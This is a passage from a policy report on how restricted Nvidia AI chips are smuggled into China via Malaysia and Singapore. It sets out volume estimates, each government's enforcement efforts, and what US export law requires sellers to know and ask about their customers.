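Honest trade can also produce a gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a factory in Malaysia sends a server to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a Chinese bank, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia makes many servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has been assembling racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro began shipping from its new capacity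 there, up to 5,000 racks a month, in late 2024, according to TrendForce (2025). Some of those servers could lawfully go to China because they contain no restricted chips.

The two countries may also classify the same goods differently, one as servers and the other as parts, or differ in how they treat goods that pass through a free-trade zone. Freight and insurance, which China's figures include and Malaysia's normally do not, are far too small to explain a sixfold difference. Prices would help to separate these explanations, because a server with eight restricted chips costs $250,000 or more, many times the price of an ordinary one.

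The gap could also understate smuggling. It covers only one route, and it misses servers declared to Chinese customs as another product or not declared at all. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. Unless most of the gap has an innocent cause, records that openly name a restricted chip evidently reveal very little of the smuggling.

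Figures for goods entering Malaysia are much weaker evidence of how many chips have reached China. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Malaysia was building large data centres at the time, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. Some of the servers may have gone on to China, but the export figures don't show whether any did.

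Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is meant to cover smuggling by every route, so it already includes any chips smuggled through Malaysia. Adding the Malaysian gap to it would count those chips twice.

### What has come out in 2026

All of these models stop at the end of 2025. The largest new figure comes from The Information, as reported by Grunewald, who co-wrote CNAS's estimate. Two people who know Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, said she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China.

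That is more than the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list of known cases. If the claim is true, and most of the claimed chips are not already on the list, Epoch AI was right to assume that much of the trade had gone undetected. But the number comes from two people's accounts, it is unclear how much it overlaps with Megaspeed's own purchases, and some of the shipments may date from 2026.

Newer criminal cases, such as those in Keelung and against Earthmade's owner, are much smaller. Tom's Hardware reports in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that prosecutors charged a Chinese national in November 2026 over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips each, the servers would hold about 7,300 chips, though the case may overlap with one Epoch AI had already counted.

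It is hard to say whether smuggling rose or fell this year. American investigators disrupted several large operations, and the US government began to license H200 exports to China, which should have made smuggling less attractive. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy, so legal imports can have met only a small part of the demand.

### Smuggled chips in China's total supply

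ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. About 904,000 came from Chinese chip companies, 460,000 from lawful imports and 452,000 from smuggling. The other 1,026,000 were in data centres abroad that Chinese companies could use remotely.

The figure for remote use is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud providers how much of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say. A separate ChinaTalk article estimated the total from what Chinese AI models need for training and use, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This match supports the overall total but not the estimate of smuggled chips, because a model needs the same amount of computing whether its chips are smuggled, Chinese-made or rented.

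The next table keeps ChinaTalk's figures for the other sources and varies the amount of smuggling.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of chips inside China | Share including rented chips abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch AI, low end) | 18% | 11% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 25% | 16% |
| 660,000 (Epoch AI, median) | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million (Epoch AI, high end) | 54% | 40% |

Counting rented chips makes a large difference to the total. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

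These shares also depend on the unit of measurement, which ignores memory and so undervalues the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought lawfully. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models. To allow for this, CNAS made separate estimates for training and running models, in which smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 and 6 per cent of its capacity for running models.

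All of the figures include any chips that have since broken down. Failures may be a bigger problem with smuggled hardware because Nvidia does not service it, though Chinese engineers may be able to do many of the repairs.

### Whether the amount matters

Nvidia has called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and a non-factor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This is defensible on a world scale, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the American company xAI had. New capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so chips smuggled in 2024 make up a smaller share of the total each year.

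China also gets AI computing power from domestic chips and overseas rentals. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as its main supplier, at least by rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Chinese companies may already get twice as much computing power from renting abroad as from smuggled chips, if ChinaTalk's estimates are right. In that case, stopping all smuggling might mainly increase demand for rentals.

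Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's figure for everything Huawei has supplied, about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Compared with that supply, smuggling would be a drop in the bucket, as Nvidia describes it, only if the true number were far below the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

CNAS concluded that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls. It noted that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training hardware was known had used Chinese chips. Smuggling also brings in the chips the controls are most meant to keep out. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers reportedly belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

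Smuggling has considerably reduced the American lead in AI computing power, but a large lead remains. The national totals therefore do not support the stronger view that smuggling has defeated the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That is about 14 million H100-equivalents, based on the world total of 20 million that ChinaTalk cites. Without smuggling, the United States would have roughly ten times as much computing power as there is inside China. It has about seven times as much under Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, and about five times as much under the high-end estimate.

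National totals may be the wrong comparison for judging the risk from a single very powerful model, since training one takes many chips in one place. A few tens of thousands of chips in one data centre could be enough, but two hundred in each of a thousand offices would be of little use. The Chinese dealers whom journalists interviewed mostly described small orders. The Super Micro servers could have supplied a large cluster if they went to one or two buyers, but the estimates do not show who has them.

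## What the governments along the route check

A server maker usually doesn't know where a machine goes after the buyer takes delivery. Governments can find out much more, because they can compare many companies' customs declarations, obtain bank records and question people who face punishment for lying. But chips on their way to China often pass through several countries, and each government has only some of the records.

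### What American officials can see

BIS and the customs service can read the export filings of every American seller. They could notice, for example, that three apparently unrelated companies are sending servers to the same warehouse in Johor, which no one seller could see. BIS may also compare filings with invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse records, but Avellar and Grunewald could not establish how systematically it does this. In the Houston case, agents examined the false "adapter" filings only after hearing about a suspicious warehouse.

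The filings also leave out many shipments, because a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia needs no American filing. BIS can demand the seller's records, as the Commerce Department did when it asked Nvidia about Megaspeed in May 2025, but it first has to suspect a particular buyer.

BIS has several hundred employees to administer controls on goods ranging from machine tools to chips. Its budget was $191 million in mid-2025, according to CNAS, and its spending on enforcement had fallen in real terms while it took on the Russian sanctions and the chip controls. CNAS put the enforcement budget at about $55 million a year and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases.

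The White House asked Congress to give BIS $313 million for fiscal year 2026 and $450 million for 2027. The second request is more than twice the agency's 2025 budget, but Congress decides how much BIS gets. More money would pay for better software and more investigators but would not give them any authority in Malaysia.

### How an inspection abroad works

BIS calls its visits to foreign buyers end-use checks. A pre-licence check comes before BIS decides on an application, and a post-shipment verification comes after the goods arrive. An export control officer based at an American embassy usually makes the visit, but BIS sometimes sends agents from the United States. They compare the goods with the shipping records, ask the buyer how it is using the goods, and look for signs that the buyer is not what it claimed to be.

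American officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent and the buyer's cooperation. If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can also list a company if its government prevents a check for 60 days, and move it to the stricter trade blacklist after another 60 days.

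The June 2025 visit to Megaspeed was a post-shipment verification. American and Singaporean officers checked goods, documents and compliance with the stated end use, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024.

BIS can make few such visits in the region. In mid-2025 it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia, according to Erich Grunewald, cited by Beven in *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear*, an article in The Economist. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects. An officer who visited one a week would need more than two years to see them all, and by then the first visits would be out of date.

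Inspectors also need to know how many chips a site should have. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many should be in a given building today. Ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, though BIS requires them from "Data Center Validated End Users", operators it has approved in advance, which must also report twice a year. At any other data centre, an inspector could count 2,000 genuine servers without knowing that there should be 3,000.

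### Why Singapore's sales figures mislead

Singapore attracted suspicion partly because Nvidia's accounts made it look as if Chinese orders had moved there. Before the first controls in 2022, China provided about 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. By mid-2025, according to Beven, China's share had fallen to 13 per cent and Singapore's had more than doubled to nearly 18 per cent.

Tham reports that Singapore accounts for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in more recent figures, but that only 1 per cent of the chips are used there. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. The sales figures therefore don't show that a fifth of Nvidia's chips passed through Singapore's port, let alone that they went on to China.

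They also do not show that the chips stayed out of China. Singapore's customs officers cannot inspect a shipment that never enters the country, but its police can investigate the company that ordered it and the bank account used to pay for it. The country's main criminal case began with orders placed in Singapore.

### The fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore charged two Singaporeans, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Alan Wei Zhaolun, and one Chinese man, Li Ming, with fraud. Prosecutors said the case involved servers worth $390 million. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026), investigators preliminarily found that Dell and Super Micro servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia.

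Singapore police say the accused committed fraud by lying to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use servers bought from them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). On this theory, the fraud was complete when the seller supplied the goods because of a false statement, wherever the servers went next. A conviction would therefore not establish that any of them reached China.

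Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they charged four companies and added fraud and money-laundering charges against several of the accused. By then the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets. Wei faced 11 charges, and prosecutors alleged that he had put more than S$38 million of the proceeds towards a house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). None of the four people charged had entered a plea by 1 July.

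On 13 November prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe and also charged two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. The police allege that Superphi and NJ Global Financial obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Aperia was already on Epoch AI's list of known diversions, with an estimated 15,600 chips, so that estimate probably already includes the 917 servers.

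Under Singapore's approach, a seller's questions about the end user are useful even if the buyer lies. The server maker may never discover the lie, but the police can use the signed end-user statement to build a fraud case. If Dell had not cared who the end user was, it would have been much harder to show that anyone had defrauded it.

### Singapore's position on American controls

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It does expect companies there to take such controls into account, and it prosecutes those that break Singaporean law while evading them. Openly sending a server to China in breach of the EAR would not in itself be a crime in Singapore, but lying to the supplier or to customs might be.

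Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. The ministry says no foreign government had asked them to investigate. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, eventually received a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information, and Singapore barred her from returning.

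On 12 November 2026 Singapore said it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials during that investigation (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Six days later, after a meeting with the head of BIS, Singapore's digital ministry said both sides had acknowledged their strong record of cooperation. These statements are not strictly contradictory, since American agents did inspect Megaspeed alongside Singaporean officers, but a joint inspection does not mean that Singapore received the Americans' evidence. The Commerce Department had suspected Megaspeed for months before Singapore opened its case, and the department's records of Nvidia's sales could have helped the Singaporean police check what they were told.

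### Malaysia's permit

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for the export, transshipment and transit of American AI chips. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry introduced the requirement under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, Malaysia's export-control law. High-performance AI chips were not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic items, so the ministry relied on a section of the Act that covers unlisted goods. That section requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping an item that it knows or reasonably suspects will be misused.

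The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers their own legal reason to stop a shipment, so they do not have to decide whether it breaks American law. Freight forwarders can also ask customers whether they have a permit. But smugglers who declare their servers as something else will not apply for one, so customs officers still have to find the goods.

Malaysia has no matching control on imports. Importers do not need a licence for AI chips, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their customers are, Teoh reports. Without a record of arrivals, officials cannot easily tell that 500 servers have disappeared from Johor.

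Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of AI chip importers, which it could use to track shipments in a public registry. In parliament on 1 December 2026, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

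Malaysian officials probably could have found out more by themselves. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate Megaspeed's imports, so the data were good enough for journalists to identify one very large buyer. Malaysia could also have asked why China recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded leaving for China. Customs data would have given Johari's staff somewhere to start, though not a complete list, because a declaration may name a forwarder or fail to say which chips are in a server.

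The government's public statements about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, changed within days. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". On 13 November his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was working with customs to find out whether imported chips had left the country. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary by 18 November, though Johari said he had still received no evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026) reports that a deputy minister announced a wider review of AI chip shipments the next day.

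Sixteen months after the permit requirement began, the ministry was still trying to establish whether anyone had broken it. The government may not want to investigate data-centre companies closely, because it depends on the investment they bring. Data centres accounted for 43.9 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, compared with 0.4 per cent in 2021. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Renting that capacity to Chinese customers was generally lawful.

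### Taiwan

Taiwan is better placed than Malaysia to know where chips first go, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and many servers ship from there. Taiwan exported $3.6 billion of graphics processors to Malaysia in the first quarter of 2025, nearly as much as in all of 2024, according to Beven.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. Exporters need permits for what Taiwanese law calls strategic high-tech commodities, and the government keeps a list of foreign companies that require particular care. It added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to the list in June 2025. But a permit to send a server to Malaysia records only what the exporter declared. The Keelung indictment over 130 servers shows that Taiwanese prosecutors are willing to bring cases themselves.

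### Replies to the November rule

The United States announced on 16 November 2026 that it would require licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. The Commerce Department said these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Neither Singapore nor Malaysia refused to cooperate.

Wong said that Singapore could manage the effect on goods that were only billed there. He was more concerned about chips that companies in Singapore use, and he offered to help American officials check on them. Singapore's ministries said they wanted "trusted access" for local businesses, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). By 24 November the two governments were working on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export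 enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026). Singapore still does not enforce the controls itself, but such a mechanism could make that less important.

Malaysia told its data centres to comply. It later ordered the operators of all 117 approved projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed or the six related companies that the United States had blacklisted. The order goes further than Singapore's stated position because it applies an American blacklist to companies that no court has convicted.

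The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies could be exported only to the United States, but would not let Washington stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was mostly talking about chips made in Malaysian factories, whereas the November rule covers chips that enter the country and the computing power that data centres sell. On 6 December he called the American restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control, and he asked two ministers to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

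Malaysian companies have reason to comply whatever their government says. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled while lenders waited for clarity from Washington. One said no lender would deal with a company once the United States began investigating it. A bank can require a data centre to identify its customers, although Malaysian law does not.

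### China's position

China's government considers the American controls illegitimate. It has long argued that the United States stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry, and that no country has the right to impose its trade restrictions on companies elsewhere. It warned of retaliation over the November rule.

This objection is weaker because China claims similar powers. In October 2025 it announced controls on foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended them the next month. Still, other governments do not have to accept either country's claim, and Singapore refuses to enforce unilateral controls from either.

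Reselling a smuggled Nvidia chip inside China does not break Chinese law just because exporting it broke American law. Importing the chip can break Chinese law, since China has its own import permits for the H200 and its customs law applies to false declarations. Chinese customs officers may therefore have some of the best records of what has arrived, but their government has no reason to help the United States enforce rules it rejects.

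Chinese law can also pressure companies that follow American rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 allows Beijing to act against those that help enforce foreign measures it considers discriminatory. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone helping to enforce American restrictions on Huawei's Ascend chips might be breaking that law. A Malaysian data centre that turns away Chinese customers to satisfy BIS could face a complaint from Beijing.

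Since American agents cannot expect help in China, the last practical place to stop a shipment is usually the country before it.

### Which failures belong to governments

Singapore and Malaysia never agreed to enforce American export rules, so it would be unfair to accuse them of failing to do so. Before July 2025, a Malaysian reseller that honestly declared a shipment of H100s to Shenzhen would have broken American law, but Malaysia did not yet require a permit for it. The lack of any government review before sales to most Malaysian buyers was mainly an American failure, because the United States had chosen not to require a licence for those sales and had one officer in the region to check on the buyers.

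Malaysia is responsible for what happened after it introduced its own permit, because it required permission for chips to leave but did not set up a way to find out which chips had arrived. Johari is right that American information would help, but Malaysia did not need U.S. approval to make importers register.

The United States is also mostly responsible for the failure to share information. Warning every server maker might have alerted Megaspeed and harmed the investigation, but helping Singapore's police, who were investigating the same company, would have carried much less risk. A server maker that sold to Megaspeed in 2025 can reasonably be excused for not knowing of the US government's suspicions, but not for failing to ask who owned the company or how it would pay.

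Sellers are also responsible for information that only they have. One server-company executive told The Economist that properly verifying every end user was "practically impossible". That is a poor excuse for not knowing the first buyer, though it may be true of machines that are resold several times after delivery. According to Teoh, Nvidia already requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. Some Malaysian data centres therefore have to give Nvidia information that their own government does not require.

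American export filings would give only some of the importers' names for the list Malaysia has requested, because many servers come straight from Taiwan. Licence applications under the November rule will supply more names for future sales. The sales records of Nvidia, the server makers and their distributors are probably the best source for chips already in Malaysia.

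## What US law requires an exporter to know and ask

American export law does not require a seller to verify every end user. A seller that ships without a required licence is liable even if it did not know it needed one. It is usually liable for a buyer's later diversion of the goods only if it had "knowledge" of the diversion, and it commits a crime only if it acts wilfully.

| Conduct | State of mind the government must prove | Maximum penalty per violation |
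|---|---|---|
| Exporting without a required licence | None | Civil: $374,474 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater |
| Selling, moving or servicing goods in connection with somebody's violation | Knowledge | The same |
| Any violation, prosecuted as a crime | Wilfulness | $1 million fine, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals |

The maximums come from BIS's *Penalties*. According to Baker McKenzie, agencies normally raise civil penalties for inflation each January, but they had to keep the 2025 figures for 2026 because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data.

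The fixed sum hardly matters for AI servers. Twice the transaction's value exceeds the fixed sum for any transaction above about $187,000, and a single server with eight restricted chips costs more than that. An illegal sale of $500 million could bring a civil penalty of $1 billion.

BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from any transaction under the EAR and bars everyone else from taking part in its exports. BIS can do this temporarily, for up to 180 days at a time, without hearing from the company first. A server maker that depends on American chips might fear losing its export privileges more than a fine.

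### Exporting without a licence

The basic prohibition in BIS's *Part 764*, the part of the EAR on violations, does not mention the exporter's state of mind. A server maker that wrongly classifies a server as too weak to need a licence and ships it to Shenzhen has committed a violation. Under BIS's *Part 732*, failing to classify an item correctly does not excuse a missing licence.

Penalties for small violations are usually far below the maximum. SP Industries, a Pennsylvania maker of laboratory equipment, paid $80,000 in 2021 to settle four violations of the basic prohibition, according to Torres Trade Law's *EAR Enforcement Actions in 2021 BIS Enforcement Digest*. The company also had to complete two annual audits of its export compliance and hire an outside consultant for another audit.

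Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on what the seller knows. The headquarters rule worked this way in Malaysia until November 2026, so a seller deceived about a buyer's Chinese parent faced little risk of a penalty. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries unless the recipient qualifies as American-headquartered. A seller that ships without a required licence is now liable whatever it believed about the buyer.

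### What counts as knowledge

Part 764 also makes it illegal to, among other things, sell, transport, finance or service an item with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur". This covers sales inside the United States. Hao Global's supplier delivered the chips to an American buyer, but would still have broken the law if it had known the buyer was about to smuggle them.

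The EAR definition of "knowledge", reproduced on Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts.

Suppose a salesperson knows that a Thai buyer has no data centre, that a Hong Kong company is paying, and that the buyer has turned down free installation, but nobody has mentioned China. If the salesperson ships anyway, BIS could argue that anyone who knew those facts must have realised the chips were probably going to China. If the salesperson instead refuses to open an email about the buyer's owners, BIS could argue wilful avoidance. A seller that had no warning and never thought to ask has been careless at most, which the definition doesn't cover.

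The definition gives no percentage for "high probability". The same phrase has been in American anti-bribery law since 1988, where it applies to companies whose agents pay bribes for them. Both rules are meant to stop a company from profiting by leaving the illegal part to someone else and not asking about it.

The probability has to concern a particular fact, so general awareness that some chips reach China is probably not enough. Jensen Huang's admission to the Senate that he believed smuggling was happening does not by itself make any one Nvidia sale a knowing violation. He has also said that Nvidia never supplied a buyer it thought was sending restricted chips to China, but the company could still have had knowledge in the legal sense if it avoided forming that belief by ignoring the evidence.

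American sanctions on Iran use a similar test. A seller to a third country violates them if it has "knowledge or reason to know" that the goods are intended specifically for Iran. The law firm Steptoe says that, under Treasury guidance, a seller may have reason to know if its buyer deals exclusively or predominantly with Iran. That guidance does not bind BIS, but its reasoning applies easily to sales to a Malaysian reseller whose customers are mostly in mainland China.

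### Helping a violation without knowing it

Liability for other people's violations generally requires knowledge. An exception is Part 764's prohibition on causing, aiding or abetting a violation, which BIS reads as imposing strict liability. Export lawyers disagree about how far this exception goes.

FedEx challenged this reading and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2022) relied on the wording of the statute, its own precedent, and deference to the government on national security. According to Export Compliance Daily (2022), the court also noted that FedEx had settled export charges in 2011 and 2017, and so had long known how the Commerce Department read the rule.

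The precedent concerned American signal generators that went from Germany to Iran. An administrative judge dismissed the charge against Iran Air because nobody had shown that the airline knowingly broke the law, but a Commerce Department under secretary rejected that reasoning, according to vLex's *Iran Air v. Kugelman*. JD Supra reports that the appeals court then held that "causing" a violation is a strict-liability offence.

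Two years after the FedEx ruling, the same court took a narrower view of aiding and abetting under a different law. The Agriculture Department had fined Amazon $1 million for aiding illegal imports of plant and animal products that overseas sellers had sent to its warehouses. The D.C. Circuit (2024) set the fine aside, reasoning that civil liability for aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation. Reed Smith presents the ruling as an example of how courts treat agencies now that the Supreme Court has told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

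The Amazon ruling did not overturn the FedEx ruling, and judges may still defer to BIS on national security. But BIS would find it hard to use the FedEx ruling against a chip maker for a diversion three resales later. FedEx itself carries parcels across the border, whereas BIS would have to show that Nvidia's original sale caused or aided a re-export by a company Nvidia may never have heard of.

In a criminal case, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on evidence of coded messages, fake labels and false leases, because people who believe they are acting legally seldom use them.

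### The know-your-customer guidance

Under BIS's guidance in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller has "no affirmative duty" to investigate a customer's statements if nothing about the order looks suspicious. It can rely on those statements and repeat them in its own export papers.

When there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user or the final destination, then review all the information again in light of the answers. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't and the seller ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge. It can instead refuse the order, or give BIS the facts and wait.

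The guidance lists 29 red flags, including:

- a customer with little or no business background
- a product that does not fit the buyer's business, such as lasers for a small bakery
- an offer of cash for something very expensive that buyers would normally finance
- a refusal of routine installation, training or maintenance
- a freight forwarder named as the final destination
- an evasive answer about whether the goods are for domestic use or export

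Several of these fit the known cases. Janford Realtor's name suggested a property business rather than a computing one, and Hao Global had virtually no assets, according to prosecutors.

Red flag 21 matters most for chips, because it applies when a seller does not know who will ultimately own or use the goods. BIS gives the example of a distributor that orders factory equipment but has no factory. It says the warning applies particularly where a seller would typically know the end user, as with advanced computing items. A server maker can still sell through a reseller, but it should not accept the reseller's name in place of the end user's.

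The last item on the list is not in force. It would require a seller that knows a foreign buyer has a blacklisted shareholder to find out how large the stake is, or to get a licence if one might be needed. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones this duty, along with the wider rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, until 10 January 2027.

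BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information to avoid learning of a violation. A sales manager who tells customers not to say where the servers are going is self-blinding. Self-blinding gives a company no protection, and BIS will usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

An employee's knowledge can count as the company's. BIS therefore expects firms to have procedures for bringing suspicious facts to senior staff who can judge them, and says that not having such procedures could itself be a form of self-blinding.

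Super Micro's claim that it, too, was deceived is weaker if Liaw and Chang knew that the servers were going to China. BIS could argue that their knowledge counts as the company's, because both men worked for it and the sales brought it revenue. Super Micro could reply that the two acted against the company and hid the truth from the people responsible for finding it. No court has decided either point.

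### The chip guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 BIS published separate guidance on preventing the diversion of advanced chips. It added red flags drawn from the methods smugglers were using, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before the October 2022 controls, a delivery or installation address the seller does not know, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity, cooling and space for the servers.

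BIS recommended that sellers check when a new customer was founded, who owns it and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. It also recommended that they get a signed statement about the end user and end use, and assess whether the data centre can run the equipment.

None of these checks is compulsory in itself. BIS cannot fine a company merely for failing to look up a customer's founding date. The older know-your-customer guidance is not binding either, and BIS states there that the guidance "does not change or interpret the EAR". The binding rule is the ban on acting with knowledge, together with the definition of "knowledge". But a seller that ignores a published red flag will find it much harder to argue later that it did not understand what the facts meant.

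BIS (2004) proposed deleting that disclaimer and creating a "safe harbor", a set of steps that would protect sellers who followed them. The disclaimer remains, and the current guidance has no safe harbor. Even a careful seller therefore cannot be sure in advance that it has done enough. This also lets careless sellers argue that nobody told them exactly what to do.

Checks become binding when BIS writes them into a rule or a licence. For example, under the Federal Register notice of January 2026, Chinese companies receiving H200s must screen their customers. A seller that breaks the conditions of its licence violates the EAR, just as it would by exporting without a required licence.

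### A Malaysian order for 2,000 servers

In a hypothetical case set in October 2026, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur asks an American server maker for 2,000 servers, each with eight H200s. The reseller says the servers are for a data-centre company in Johor that was founded four months ago. The order is worth at least $500 million.

The server maker already faces red flags. It is dealing with a reseller, and the end user has no business history and was founded after the chip controls began. The server maker cannot simply accept a signed form saying that the servers will stay in Johor.

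The server maker has to ask who the data-centre company's ultimate parent is, where the money comes from, and exactly where the servers will go. It should also ask about electricity. An AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 of them need about 20 megawatts before cooling. A company that has built such a site will have a supply agreement with the utility and a contract for the building, and the server maker can call the utility and the landlord to confirm them.

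The EAR does not prescribe particular documents, but the answers an exporter receives must explain the red flags. A document from an independent party is more useful for explaining them than one the buyer wrote. The table shows how the server maker could reasonably respond under the rules of October 2026.

| What the server maker learns | Could it ship? |
|---|---|
| The reseller will not name the end user | No |
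| A well-known Malaysian property group owns the company, and its bank confirms the funding | Yes, if the site also checks out |
| The building has 3 megawatts of power | No, unless there is a credible plan for the rest |
| The ultimate parent is in Shenzhen | Only with a licence |
| Nobody can establish who the parent is | No, unless BIS approves |
| A Chinese company will rent some of the servers for ordinary business | Yes, if it does not own the data centre |
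| The company wants delivery to a freight forwarder near the airport | Not until somebody explains why |

Suppose the answers are good and the server maker ships. A month later, one of its engineers gets a repair request from Hong Kong for a server with a serial number from the Johor order. The server maker now has strong evidence of a violation. If it repairs the server without resolving the apparent violation, it risks violating the EAR too. It should also stop further deliveries to the buyer. If it told BIS that the servers were for use in Johor, it has to correct that statement promptly, because BIS treats such statements as continuing to apply.

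An exporter that learns of diversion has no general duty to report it. Part 764 says only that a person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS. A server maker can therefore stop selling to a suspicious buyer without telling anyone, and the buyer can go to a competitor, as Megaspeed may have done.

If the same order arrived today, the server maker would need a licence even with perfect answers, unless the data-centre company had an American parent. The answers would still matter because they would go into the application, and a false one would be a separate violation. The Chinese renter would also need a closer look. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the new control on large-scale renting depends on the seller's knowledge too.

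### The foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS began requiring chip factories, or foundries, to treat certain chips as controlled until somebody shows that they are not. This is the opposite of its approach to server makers, which may trust their customers until something looks wrong.

In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which had been on the US trade blacklist since 2019. The silicon appeared to match an order TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US authorities. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, and BIS blacklisted it in January 2025. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

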